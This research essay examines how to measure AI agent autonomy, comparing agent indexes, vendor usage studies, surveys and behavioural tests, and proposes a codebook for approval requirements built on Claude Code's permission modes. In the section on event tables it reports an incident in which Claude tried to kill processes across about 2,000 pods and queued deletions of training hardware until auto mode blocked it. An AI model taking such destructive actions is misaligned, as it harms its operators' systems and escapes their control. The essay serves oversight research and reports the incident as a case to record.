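GPT-5.5 read the documents and scored each configuration from 0 to 1 on eight features of "available autonomy": planning, information access, tool integration, artifact creation, workflow coordination, iteration, workflow execution and background continuation. A score of 1 means the feature is central and explicitly documented. Lower scores reflect how fully the product supports the feature, including any documented limits. The autonomy index is the unweighted average of the eight scores.

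None of the eight features covers whether an agent needs approval to act. An agent that planned, searched, used tools and completed workflows could score well on most of them even if it stopped for permission at every step, although GPT-5.5 could have given it lower scores for documented limits. Caro-Burnett puts tools for guiding and overseeing the agent in a second index, interface richness, which also averages eight features, including governance, observability and intervention.

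Equal weights have odd effects when the goal is to measure autonomy. An agent that can work all night unattended but creates no documents loses as many points as one that creates documents but stops when the user leaves. A product can also gain autonomy points by connecting to more tools, even if people supervise it as closely as before. The index seems to measure how much of a job a product is equipped to do, which is closer to capability, or to the agency that some researchers score separately from autonomy.

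Small differences between the scores mean little, even though the scores are given to three decimal places. Codex scores 0.906 and Claude Code 0.900, but a difference of 0.05 on one feature would be enough to produce that gap. Caro-Burnett also does not describe a second coder, so readers cannot tell how much the scores would vary from one coder to another.

The correlation between autonomy and interface richness is 0.55 across all 35 configurations and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. This may be because vendors sell the two together, as the model predicts. But Caro-Burnett points out that some product features count towards both indexes, so part of the correlation comes from how the indexes are defined.

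### Comparing the two datasets

The table lists eight of the nine shared products, in order of Caro-Burnett's autonomy score. The ninth, the Claude chat assistant, scores 0.312 and is in the group that the Index's paper places at L1 to L3. For the two enterprise platforms, the level describes the finished agents. The range for Salesforce's platform comes from the AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry.

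| Product | Level in the Index's entry | Caro-Burnett: autonomy | Caro-Burnett: interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | L1–L3 | 0.906 | 0.840 |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | 0.900 | 0.811 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | 0.821 | 0.706 |
| Copilot Studio agents | L2–L4 | 0.816 | 0.902 |
| Agentforce agents | L3–L4 | 0.796 | 0.931 |
| Browser Use | L5 | 0.713 | 0.431 |
| ChatGPT | L1–L2 | 0.325 | 0.288 |
| Gemini | L1–L2 | 0.223 | 0.166 |

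Both datasets place ChatGPT and Gemini at the bottom, but they order the other six products in reverse. As Caro-Burnett's score falls from Codex to Browser Use, the lowest level in the Index's range rises from L1 to L5 and never drops. The result is similar for the highest level in each range, which differs in nine pairs of these six products, such as Browser Use and Claude Code. Caro-Burnett's scores rank all nine pairs in the opposite order.

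This reversal involves only six products and is so neat partly by luck, but it shows how misleading a summary of agreement could be. With ChatGPT and Gemini included, the Index gives the two products different highest levels in 21 pairs. The two datasets agree on the order of 12 of those pairs, all of which compare a chat assistant with an agent.

The rankings most likely reverse because the datasets measure different things. The Index rates a product as more autonomous when the user has fewer ways to take part. Browser Use gets L5 because it plans and executes everything itself and the coders saw no way for the user to join in. In Caro-Burnett's dataset, a lack of controls lowers the interface score, and Browser Use has by far the lowest interface score of the six. The autonomy score in that dataset depends on how many kinds of work a product supports, and a programming agent that edits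 files, runs commands and coordinates workflows supports more than Browser Use does.

The difference in definition also explains why Claude Code and Codex have such low minimum levels. Both let users choose a mode in which the agent does very little without asking. Such a mode extends the range down to L1 under the Index's rules, but it doesn't lower a feature score. Two products outside the overlap show the same contrast. Feng, McDonald and Zhang gave Devin as an example of L4 and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as an example of L5. Caro-Burnett scores Devin at 0.929, the highest of all 35 configurations, and Voyager at 0.850.

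Thin documentation may widen the gap, because it pushes the two measures in opposite directions. The coders rated Browser Use L5 because they "have not seen affordances for any kind of user interaction" apart from assigning the task. If the product has a control that nobody documented, that level is too high. Caro-Burnett's scoring counts an undocumented feature as zero, so if the product has the feature, its autonomy score is too low. Claude Code's documentation is much fuller, and Staufer and colleagues chose its entry as their sample because it had no gaps. The two products' autonomy scores differ by 0.187, or about 1.5 points out of 8, so two features that GPT-5.5 couldn't find in Browser Use's documents would be enough to account for the difference. Caro-Burnett's replication files list the component scores and the evidence for each, so researchers can check whether this happened.

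The difference in dates explains less. The Index describes products as of 31 December 2025, about four months before Caro-Burnett collected documents, and programming agents changed quickly in this period. The post *Auto Mode* describes a feature that runs Claude Code every night or whenever something happens in a code repository (*Claude Code Codex and Agentic Coding 7 Auto Mode*).

If Anthropic added the feature between the two dates, it would have raised Claude Code's score for background continuation. But one feature can add at most 0.125 to the average, and subtracting that would still leave Claude Code at 0.775, ahead of Browser Use. Browser Use was already at the top of the Index's scale, so Claude Code could at most have tied it. Timing alone could have reversed the order only if Browser Use had become less autonomous.

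For anyone using these records now, a bigger problem is that they can go out of date. The Index lists Claude Code as needing permission to edit files and run commands. That entry became outdated for many new users in August 2026, less than eight months after the Index's snapshot, when Anthropic made auto mode the default.

The two datasets may also describe different versions of the same product. The Index's Browser Use entry covers both a cloud service with a chat window and code that users run themselves, while Caro-Burnett lists Browser Use as an open-source prototype. The Index's Codex entry describes the command-line tool, while Caro-Burnett's table lists only "Codex". Neither dataset has a separate row for each configuration, so readers can't match configurations across the two.

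The datasets also differ in who coded them. People chose the Index's levels after reading documents and sometimes trying the product, while a language model scored the features from archived documents. People and models may well make different mistakes, but these datasets can't be used to check, because a person and a model never answered the same question about the same documents.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly small study. Two people and a language model would each apply both sets of rules to the eight products in the table, using one archived set of documents and one named configuration per product. If all three coders still placed Browser Use above Claude Code on levels and below it on features, the definitions would explain the reversal. If the order depended on the coder, the coding method would matter more. Repeating the coding with documents from the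 other date would then show how much the products had changed.

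## What do usage records, surveys and tests add?

A vendor's documents describe permitted and default autonomy, but not how many users turn approval off or how often those users still intervene. Researchers can learn about exercised autonomy by studying usage records, surveying the organisations that deploy agents, or running the products themselves and counting what happens.

### Anthropic's study of its own customers

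Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it analysed single tool calls on the API because it has no reliable way to link a customer's requests into a session.

Anthropic measured Claude Code in turns, which are uninterrupted stretches of work by the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. The 99.9th percentile grew to over 45 minutes, but only about one turn in a thousand is that long. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users worked with the product differently, and that people returning from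 holiday moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

Approval habits changed more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Both can rise together because someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who has turned approval off has to catch mistakes as they happen. A dataset that recorded only auto-approval would miss that second kind of supervision.

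Some of the increase may have little to do with trust. Manual approval was the default, so new users had to find the setting before they could change it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been keener on automation from the start than those who stopped after 20.

Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation, so counting approval requests would miss most of the times the agent handed a decision back to the user.

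Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When Anthropic checked the results by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported one where there was none, for instance because the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, compared with 87% on minimal-complexity ones.

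Claude also scored the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgment, so that the score could reflect unforeseen circumstances. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Restaurant bookings and small code changes averaged 3 to 4, automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and cryptocurrency trading for profit 7.7. Reminders and trading score almost the same because risk is scored separately. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions with one another, since a 7 has no fixed meaning. If another vendor's model scored that vendor's traffic, nobody could tell whether its 7s matched Claude's.

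### Why the figures do not carry over to other vendors

Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, so a vendor with a slow model and no subagents could report longer turns than Anthropic even if its users watched every step. Anthropic's fast mode generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 40-minute turn to 16 minutes if the whole turn went to generating text.

The API figures overweight long tasks because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks or customers. Suppose one company's programming agent and another's email agent complete the same number of tasks, but the programming agent makes 200 calls per task and the email agent makes 2. About 99% of the sampled calls will then come from the programming agent. If only that agent has a human in the loop, about 99% of sampled calls will have human involvement, compared with half of tasks.

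People can also review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. A customer's own software might hold every email Claude writes until an employee releases it, but the agent would still look unsupervised from the API. The records can also show actions that never really happened. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude orders go through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests.

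Two identical products could look different just because their users differ. Anthropic's rates for auto-approval are 20% of sessions for new users and 40% for experienced ones. If those rates held at two vendors, the overall rate would be 24% at a vendor where new users account for 80% of sessions, and 36% at one where they account for 20%. Vendors could remove this difference by publishing separate rates for each level of experience.

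### Other records of use

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's numbers, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to log their work with programming agents in public repositories. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, but the 99.9th percentile was longer than Anthropic's, at 55 minutes. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and Claude asked for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic had found the opposite, with Claude's questions outnumbering interruptions.

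The volunteers were early adopters, most of their sessions took place after Anthropic's study, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Readers can't separate these explanations using the published figures, but the figures show how far two measurements of the same product can differ. Because the logs are public, other researchers can recode them under their own definition of approval. The logs cover eight widely used agents, although about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

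Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with 5 in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions.

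These measures capture user control that approval counts miss, since a user can switch off every approval prompt and still decide what the agent works on. But the study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. One would expect the least human involvement in runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard.

OpenAI published comparable material on Codex in June 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time each user's agents were active during a day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, close to three agents running around the clock, because overlapping turns count separately. Johnston and colleagues also left out non-interactive runs. They removed pauses of more than 30 minutes, mostly periods when Codex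 was waiting for the user, but kept shorter ones. A ten-minute wait for someone to approve a command would then seem to count as agent activity and make a closely supervised agent look busier.

The Codex results also depend heavily on who the users are. In one week, 67.4% of users on business plans never ran two agents at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI's staff are an unusually favourable case, because they have no limits on how much they can use and get plenty of informal training.

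*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compared two Perplexity products, Search and an agent called Computer, by matching 10,000 pairs of sessions, one from each product, that opened with nearly identical requests. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Matching by task removes one of the main obstacles to comparing products, but it requires both products' logs, which are hard to get when the products belong to competitors. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), Perplexity's earlier study of its Comet browser agent, dealt mainly with who uses the agent and for what.

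The published times differ in what they add up:

| Product and source | What the clock covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | One turn | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes |
| Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues | One turn, volunteers only | Median about 20 seconds; 99.9th percentile 55 minutes |
| Codex, Johnston and colleagues | All turns one OpenAI employee starts in a day | Median 2.5 hours; 99th percentile about 71 hours |
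| Perplexity Computer, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* | All autonomous work in one session | 26 minutes |

Readers can't use this table to rank the three products, because the companies measure time differently. If one person starts three 20-minute jobs at once, Anthropic's method gives three turns of 20 minutes and OpenAI's gives an hour.

Public sources allow comparisons across vendors but provide less information about supervision. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools built for agents. Action tools, which change something by, for example, editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads, but an agent may never call a downloaded tool. Stein also notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, whatever tools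 it has. The trend therefore concerns what agents can change, and a person could still be approving every action.

When agents submit code to public projects, outsiders can count the comments people make on it. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) did this for GitHub's agent and found that developers who intervened typically sent it back to work twice. The count covers only interventions that led to more work by the agent, so it doesn't show whether reviewers who accepted the code without sending it back had read it. Researchers could still apply the method to other vendors' agents without asking for anyone's logs.

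### Interviews and surveys

Organisations can describe checks that logs miss, such as a manager's review of an agent's work in a separate system. *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, a September 2026 OECD article by Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Yuko Harayama, reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person reviewed or approved the work. The organisations mostly deployed agents on structured tasks where people could verify the results and errors were limited or reversible. According to its disclaimer, the article does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views.

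An organisation can truthfully deny having "unrestricted" agents even if its agents run all night and stop only before making payments. The sample of 25 is also small. Even if it were random, finding no cases would be compatible with about 11% of all organisations having such agents, since 0.89 to the power of 25 is roughly 0.05. The sample wasn't random, and it included frontier developers, who have a commercial interest in describing agents as well controlled.

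Interviewees may also not know what their colleagues do. A head of engineering can describe an approval policy in good faith while some staff start Claude Code in bypass mode, which is how a quarter of interactive sessions start. An interviewer could learn more about how agents are actually used by asking what an agent's last ten consequential actions were and who approved each one, rather than how much autonomy the organisation allows.

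Surveys reach more organisations, but their results can be unstable. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so.

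The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, leaving about 118. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error around 56% would be about 9 percentage points. If July's sample was similar, the margin around the 19-point fall would be about 12 points, so sampling error alone would probably not explain the fall. But the two surveys sampled separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, so these margins are too narrow.

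A different mix of respondents doesn't easily explain the fall. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44%. They were more likely than the rest to answer yes in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. But the share of them answering yes fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that opinion shifted within the surveyed organisations, though not necessarily across the market. That may be right, but showing that anyone changed their answer would require surveying the same people twice.

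The question also combines practice with plans. Of the August respondents with agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes and another 24% were building towards them, for a total of 56%. Among all respondents, including those without agents, 27% already allowed them. The same month's answers could therefore be reported as 56%, 32% or 27%. On a stricter question, in Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' sponsored report *Bringing Agentic AI to the Heart of the Enterprise*, only 6% said that their organisation fully trusts agents to handle core processes from end to end. A dataset of autonomy can use only the share of respondents who already allow a named action without review, recorded in a column for self-reported practice.

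### A standard behavioural test

Researchers who can't get logs can give every product the same tasks. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so little of this testing measures autonomy itself.

A test of supervision would use easy tasks, so that even a weak agent reaches the consequential decisions. One task might be to tidy a folder of invoices, pay one from a dummy account and email a summary to a client. The tester would list the consequential decisions in advance (deleting a file, making the payment and sending the email). The tester would then start the agent with a fixed prompt, approve every request, answer questions from a script and otherwise not intervene.

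For each decision on the list, the tester records whether the agent waited for a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems for chemistry, proposes a suitable ratio:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of points where the system must wait for a human, and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions. An agent that has to wait at 6 of 8 decisions scores 0.75. The fixed list of decisions matters because raw counts of prompts depend on how an agent divides its work. One product may ask once before deleting ten files and another may ask ten times, though a person controls all ten deletions in both. Requests for information, such as the client's address, need their own column.

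Testers need a second set of runs to find out how well a user can stop an agent. They press the stop button at fixed moments, count the actions the agent completes afterwards, and then try to redirect it without ending the task. Researchers could use a published rule to convert the results into the user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. For example, the user would be an approver if the agent waits only at consequential decisions, and an observer if it never waits and offers only an off-switch.

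Existing experiments suggest that prompt wording and refusals can distort test results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) had browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity fill in the same online survey. With one style of prompt, Claude and Perplexity's agent each finished nine of ten attempts. With prompts designed to be evasive, Claude finished three and Perplexity's agent two. Agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds. An agent that refuses a task makes no approval requests, so the tester has to code that run as missing to avoid counting it as fully autonomous.

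Behaviour also varies between identical runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that succeed at a task once and then fail when the same model repeats it. Approval requests that depend on the model's judgment may also vary between runs. An agent that skips an approval request one time in five has about a 33% chance of asking every time in five test runs (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and about an 11% chance in ten.

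Running each test repeatedly is expensive. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, the cheapest agent with more than trivial success cost roughly $5 to $10 per task. At that price, testing 30 products in two configurations each, with ten tasks and five runs of each, would take 3,000 runs and cost $15,000 to $30,000. Shorter tasks would cost less, but if each run took 20 minutes of a person's time, the labour would still total 1,000 hours. Subscription usage quotas would spread the work over weeks, and a vendor might change the product in that time. Cihon and colleagues proposed code inspection in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* partly to avoid the costs and risks of running agents, but inspection requires access to the program around the model.

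A scripted tester also doesn't behave like any particular user. The results show what the product and model do when a person cooperates, so the test is a good check on documented defaults but a poor guide to exercised autonomy. Real participants would help somewhat. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) gave 31 people one-hour sessions with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, and two set tasks each. But every participant was new to such agents, and an hour-long test can't reproduce a change like the doubling of auto-approval in Anthropic's data, which took hundreds of sessions.

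### Could outside evaluators supply the logs?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is part of both arrangements, so it could in principle use the same definitions of a turn, an approval and an interruption for both Claude Code and Codex.

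METR could write the counting rules, have each company run them on its own records, and check the output on test accounts whose activity METR already knew. This would not require reading customers' conversations, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied usage with automated classifiers, without their researchers reading the underlying messages. The most useful totals would be the share of sessions with full auto-approval, interruptions per turn and actions per prompt, each broken down by the user's experience. Scripted runs should have their own row, because both companies have left them out of their main usage studies.

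Besides privacy, another obstacle is that OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, which would have to include customer usage. Both companies can also redact material, and usage totals are commercially sensitive. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the process and the differences between them. If METR did the same with usage figures, readers could see what a company had asked to change. They can't see this for the AI Agent Index because its correspondence is confidential.

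Such a release would cover two vendors, and it would still miss reviews in customers' own systems. Customers could fill part of that gap, because Claude Code can export records of its activity to the organisation that uses it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined these records with data from GitHub, and defined a turn as a run of consecutive interactions bounded by human input. Comparing its turns with Anthropic's would require knowing whether clicking "approve" counts as input, because if it does, a 40-minute job with four approvals is split into five shorter turns.

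## What should one row contain, and what should the codebook say?

An event record in conflict research has five basic parts: an actor, an action, a target, a date and a place. A single sentence of news can need more than one record. In an example from Parus Analytics, Iraqi leaders criticised Turkey on a Monday for air strikes on Kurdish militants in northern Iraq. The coder writes one record for the criticism, with the Iraqi government as actor and Turkey as target, and another for the bombing, with Turkey as actor and the Kurdish militants as target. Monday is the date of the criticism, but the sentence gives no date for the bombing, so copying "Monday" into both records would add a date that the source doesn't support.

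The action needs a category. CAMEO, which Gerner and Schrodt developed in the 2000s, has over 200 categories under 20 broader headings. Some categories overlap, which makes the scheme hard for annotators to apply, as *Synthesizing Political Zero-Shot Relation Classification via Codebook Knowledge, NLI, and ChatGPT* (2023) points out. The Open Event Data Alliance kept only the broad headings in *PLOVER*, its intended replacement for CAMEO. According to Schrodt, PLOVER splits the old codes into an event, a mode and a context, such as protest, strike and corruption. Coders can also mark an event as historical, future, hypothetical or negated, which keeps threatened attacks separate from real ones.

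### How inclusion rules change the count

Researchers also have to decide which events to include. UCDP GED, the Uppsala program's event dataset, which Sundberg and Melander presented in 2013, includes an event only if an organised group used armed force and at least one person died. The group usually needs a name, and the conflict must have reached 25 deaths in a year. ACLED, which Raleigh and colleagues introduced in 2010, has none of these requirements. It now covers political violence, demonstrations and some non-violent developments in every country.

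Eck, in *In Data We Trust?* (2012), counted the violent events in each dataset for African countries between 1997 and 2010:

| | ACLED | UCDP GED |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 34,742 | 11,418 |
| Zimbabwe | 3,399 | 40 |
| Algeria | 798 | 2,371 |

The stricter rules give a lower total, as one would expect. In Zimbabwe, 3,363 of ACLED's events were violence against civilians, and presumably most of them killed nobody or had no named perpetrator. Algeria needs another explanation, because a stricter rule can't find more events in the same reports. ACLED's coders must have had fewer reports, overlooked some events or combined events that Uppsala's coders kept apart. (Eck worked in the Uppsala department that runs UCDP, and both datasets have changed since.)

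Counting rules affect the number of events recorded, too. From a report of three weeks of fighting in one region, ACLED's coders would enter 21 events, one per day, while Uppsala's would enter one three-week event. The choice of sources also affects the count. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, report that in their earlier comparison of datasets on Nigeria, those built from international news missed many events, especially protests, that national newspapers had reported.

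None of this shows that either total is wrong. Öberg (2025) defends the Uppsala data against a comparison by ACLED researchers, objecting that the comparison treats the datasets as if they were meant to measure the same thing. A reader can only judge a count of "conflict events", or of "autonomous agents", after reading the rules behind it.

### One row for each configuration on a date

Each row should describe one configuration of a product on a given date, because a row for a whole product would force coders back to ranges like the AI Agent Index's L1 to L4 for Claude Code. The row needs the settings that define the configuration, the interface, the codes, the evidence for those codes, and the dates when a coder first and last confirmed the row.

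The codebook needs a rule for when to split a product into several rows, or the table will become too large to manage. Claude Code, for example, has six permission modes, four interfaces (terminal, VS Code, desktop and web) and five subscription plans, which makes up to 120 combinations for a single version. Most of these would have identical codes, so coders should start a new row only when at least one code differs.

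The interface sometimes passes that test. According to an older copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation, cloud sessions accept file edits without approval in every mode, while Manual mode in a terminal requires approval first. The subscription plan mostly affects which mode a session starts in, so that information belongs in a separate list of defaults that links each plan, interface and version to the row a new user would get.

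### A table of states and a table of events

Rows like these describe states, or what a configuration allows for as long as it lasts. Researchers could also build a table of events, with one row for each action an agent took or attempted without approval. The conflict format is easy to adapt for this, with the agent as the actor, the affected system as the target, and fields for the action, date and place.

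Anthropic describes an incident that would be hard to record consistently in such a table. During a long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode stopped the commands. A coder could count this as one event, two events or more than 2,000, so the codebook needs a counting rule, such as one event per command. The record also needs a status like PLOVER's to show that nothing was destroyed.

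A researcher can use a table of states to find out what share of products let an agent delete files without approval, or when a vendor changed its default. A table of events records what agents actually did, including which systems they damaged and whether anybody noticed. Event counts alone don't give a rate. If one product has ten reported deletions and another has two, the first may simply have five times as many users.

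Linking the tables makes both more useful. If a report of an unapproved deletion names the version and mode, a researcher can look up whether that configuration required approval. If it did, the agent or the program broke a rule; otherwise, the product worked as documented, and the remedy might be a different default. Many reports won't name the version, however. Uppsala's approach would exclude these events, while ACLED's would include them. Including them with a flag is better here, because users can drop flagged events later but can't restore events that nobody recorded.

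### A model entry: approval before consequential actions

The entry asks one question: "In this configuration, must a person approve this action before the agent carries it out?" The coder answers it separately for each action on a fixed list:

- changing an existing file
- running a program
- overwriting work that other people share
- sending a message outside the user's organisation
- spending money

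Approval means a person's decision about one particular action, made after the agent has proposed it. A check by another model or program doesn't count.

| Code | When to use it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The agent always waits for a person | Documentation of the rule, supported where possible by repeated tests |
| Conditional | The agent waits, or needs a person's instruction, only in circumstances that the coder writes down | Documentation or a test for each circumstance |
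| Not required | The agent can act without a person's approval | An explicit statement, or one test run without a prompt |
| Refused | The program rejects the action and doesn't ask anybody | An explicit statement, or a refusal in a test |
| No information | The coder checked every listed type of source and found no answer | A list of the sources, with dates |
| Not applicable | The agent has no tool that could perform the action | A list of the agent's tools |

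The evidence rules are deliberately unequal because one run without an approval prompt proves that the agent can act without approval, but even ten runs with prompts don't prove that it always asks.

"Not required" means a confirmed absence, and coders must keep it separate from the last two codes. Staufer and colleagues made the same distinction with "None", "None found" and "Not applicable". Similarly, in Eck's table of conflict events, a zero means that UCDP covered the country and found no events of that type, while a dot means that no conflict there was deadly enough for UCDP to include.

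Suppose a dataset covers ten products. Three require approval for payments, two don't, four can make payments but have no information about approval, and one can't make payments. Among the five products with a known answer, 60% require approval. Among all nine that can make payments, the true share could be anywhere from 33% (three of nine) to 78% (seven of nine). A coder who entered "no" wherever the documents lacked this information would report the lower bound of 33% as the actual share.

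When several sources are available, coders should prefer them in this order:

1. their own logged test of the named version
2. the vendor's technical documentation for that version
3. the vendor's announcements and release notes
4. records by independent researchers, such as the AI Agent Index
5. press reports and community posts, for leads and dates only

Test results take priority over documentation because a program may not behave as its documentation describes. For "Required", documentation takes priority because a documented general rule is stronger evidence than a handful of prompts.

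Sources will sometimes conflict. In Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default permissions ask for approval of every shell command, but in the current documentation, Manual mode runs read-only commands without asking. The product may have changed, or the announcement may have been simplified. Demarest and Langer note that datasets of armed conflict follow different rules when reports disagree on death counts. One dataset of African conflicts takes the average, and ACLED takes the lowest. They describe a safer method, in which coders record each report separately and then combine the answers under a published rule. This takes more work, but anyone who dislikes the rule can apply a different one without rereading the sources.

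The entry also needs rulings on hard cases:

- *Saved rules.* A user's rule that allows a command in advance is not approval of each later use. A session with such a rule is a different configuration and gets its own row.
- *Advance instructions.* In auto mode, users can clear a force push by naming the action and the branch, but "you can force-push" is not specific enough. The person decides before the agent proposes anything, so the code is "Conditional".
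- *Approval by software.* Developers who build on Claude Code can supply a function that answers permission requests, as Anthropic explains. The code is "Required" only if that function passes the request to a person.
- *Changes during a session.* If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, it goes back to asking the user. The coder records how the session starts and adds a note about the fallback.

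"Conditional" covers many arrangements. According to Demarest and Langer, coders apply broad categories more consistently, but narrow ones carry more information. A broad code with a written condition is a reasonable compromise, because researchers can split the category later if one condition proves common.

### Claude Code as six rows

A coder might plan three rows for Claude Code, for plan mode, default permissions and automatic approval. The last two names are ambiguous. The setting `default` means Manual mode, but in current versions most interactive sessions start in auto mode. "Automatic approval" could mean acceptEdits, which approves file edits and common file commands, auto mode, or bypassPermissions. A sixth mode, dontAsk, rejects anything that would normally need a prompt.

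The table applies the model entry to version 2.1.302, based on Anthropic's current documentation. It covers an interactive terminal session in which auto mode is available, the user has added no rules, and the file is an ordinary one inside the project folder.

| Mode | Edit a project file | Run the project's tests | Force push |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | Refused | Not required | Conditional |
| Manual (`default`) | Required | Required | Required |
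| acceptEdits | Not required | Required | Required |
| auto | Not required | Not required | Conditional |
| dontAsk | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| bypassPermissions | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and proposes changes but can't edit the source files. The second model reviews its commands, as in auto mode, so tests can run without a person's approval. How to code a force push is less certain, because the documentation describes the exception for named branches only under auto mode. A coder should test whether it also applies in plan mode.

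Once the user accepts a plan, the session leaves plan mode. One of the approval options switches it to auto mode, so a single click can approve the plan and remove most later prompts. Edits made after that choice belong in the auto row. Plan approval should still have its own column, because people seem to take it more seriously than other requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

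The dontAsk row shows why counting prompts is a poor measure of autonomy. The agent never waits for a person in either dontAsk or bypassPermissions, but in dontAsk it can do very little. A dataset that recorded only whether the agent asks would give the most and least restricted modes the same value.

The list of defaults needs its own evidence. Anthropic's documentation gives a version number, but no date, for the change that made auto mode the default on every plan. A developer's forum post, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), dates the change to an update on 25 September. The coder can enter that date with a flag marking the source as low-ranked. UCDP similarly enters the earliest possible day for an uncertain date, along with a precision code. Demarest and Langer doubt that many researchers use such codes in their analyses, so this dataset's published figures should also show the results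 without the flagged rows.

Coders also have to check which product an announcement covers. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to its August post saying that auto mode would become the default the following week in "most Claude apps" on several plans. A coder who read only that note could date Claude Code's change more than two months late.

### HubSpot Breeze in design and in use

Breeze needs at least three rows, because building an agent and running it are different activities with different people in charge.

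In design use, an employee sets up an agent, chooses its tools and decides when it should start. The coder records whether the software that helps build the agent can change live customer records during this stage. The AI Agent Index places such assistants as a group at L1 to L2, but this doesn't show whether HubSpot's can change live records, so the code is "No information" until a coder has checked HubSpot's documentation or a trial account.

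Approval for changing a customer record is coded "Required" for a deployed agent with the default approval setting, and "Not required" for one that starts on an automatic trigger and works in the background without approval. Both codes rest on Staufer and colleagues' description from the end of 2025, which is fourth in the source ranking. Staufer and colleagues also combined a company's ready-made agents with its agent builder when both served similar purposes, so a coder should confirm that each code applies to the specific Breeze product in the row.

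Under the model entry, switching the agent on doesn't count as approving its actions, because the employee who does so has approved its design but not each record it will change over the following months. A separate column should name the person who approves actions in each row, since the employee who built the agent may not be the one who answers its requests for approval.

### Keeping old rows usable

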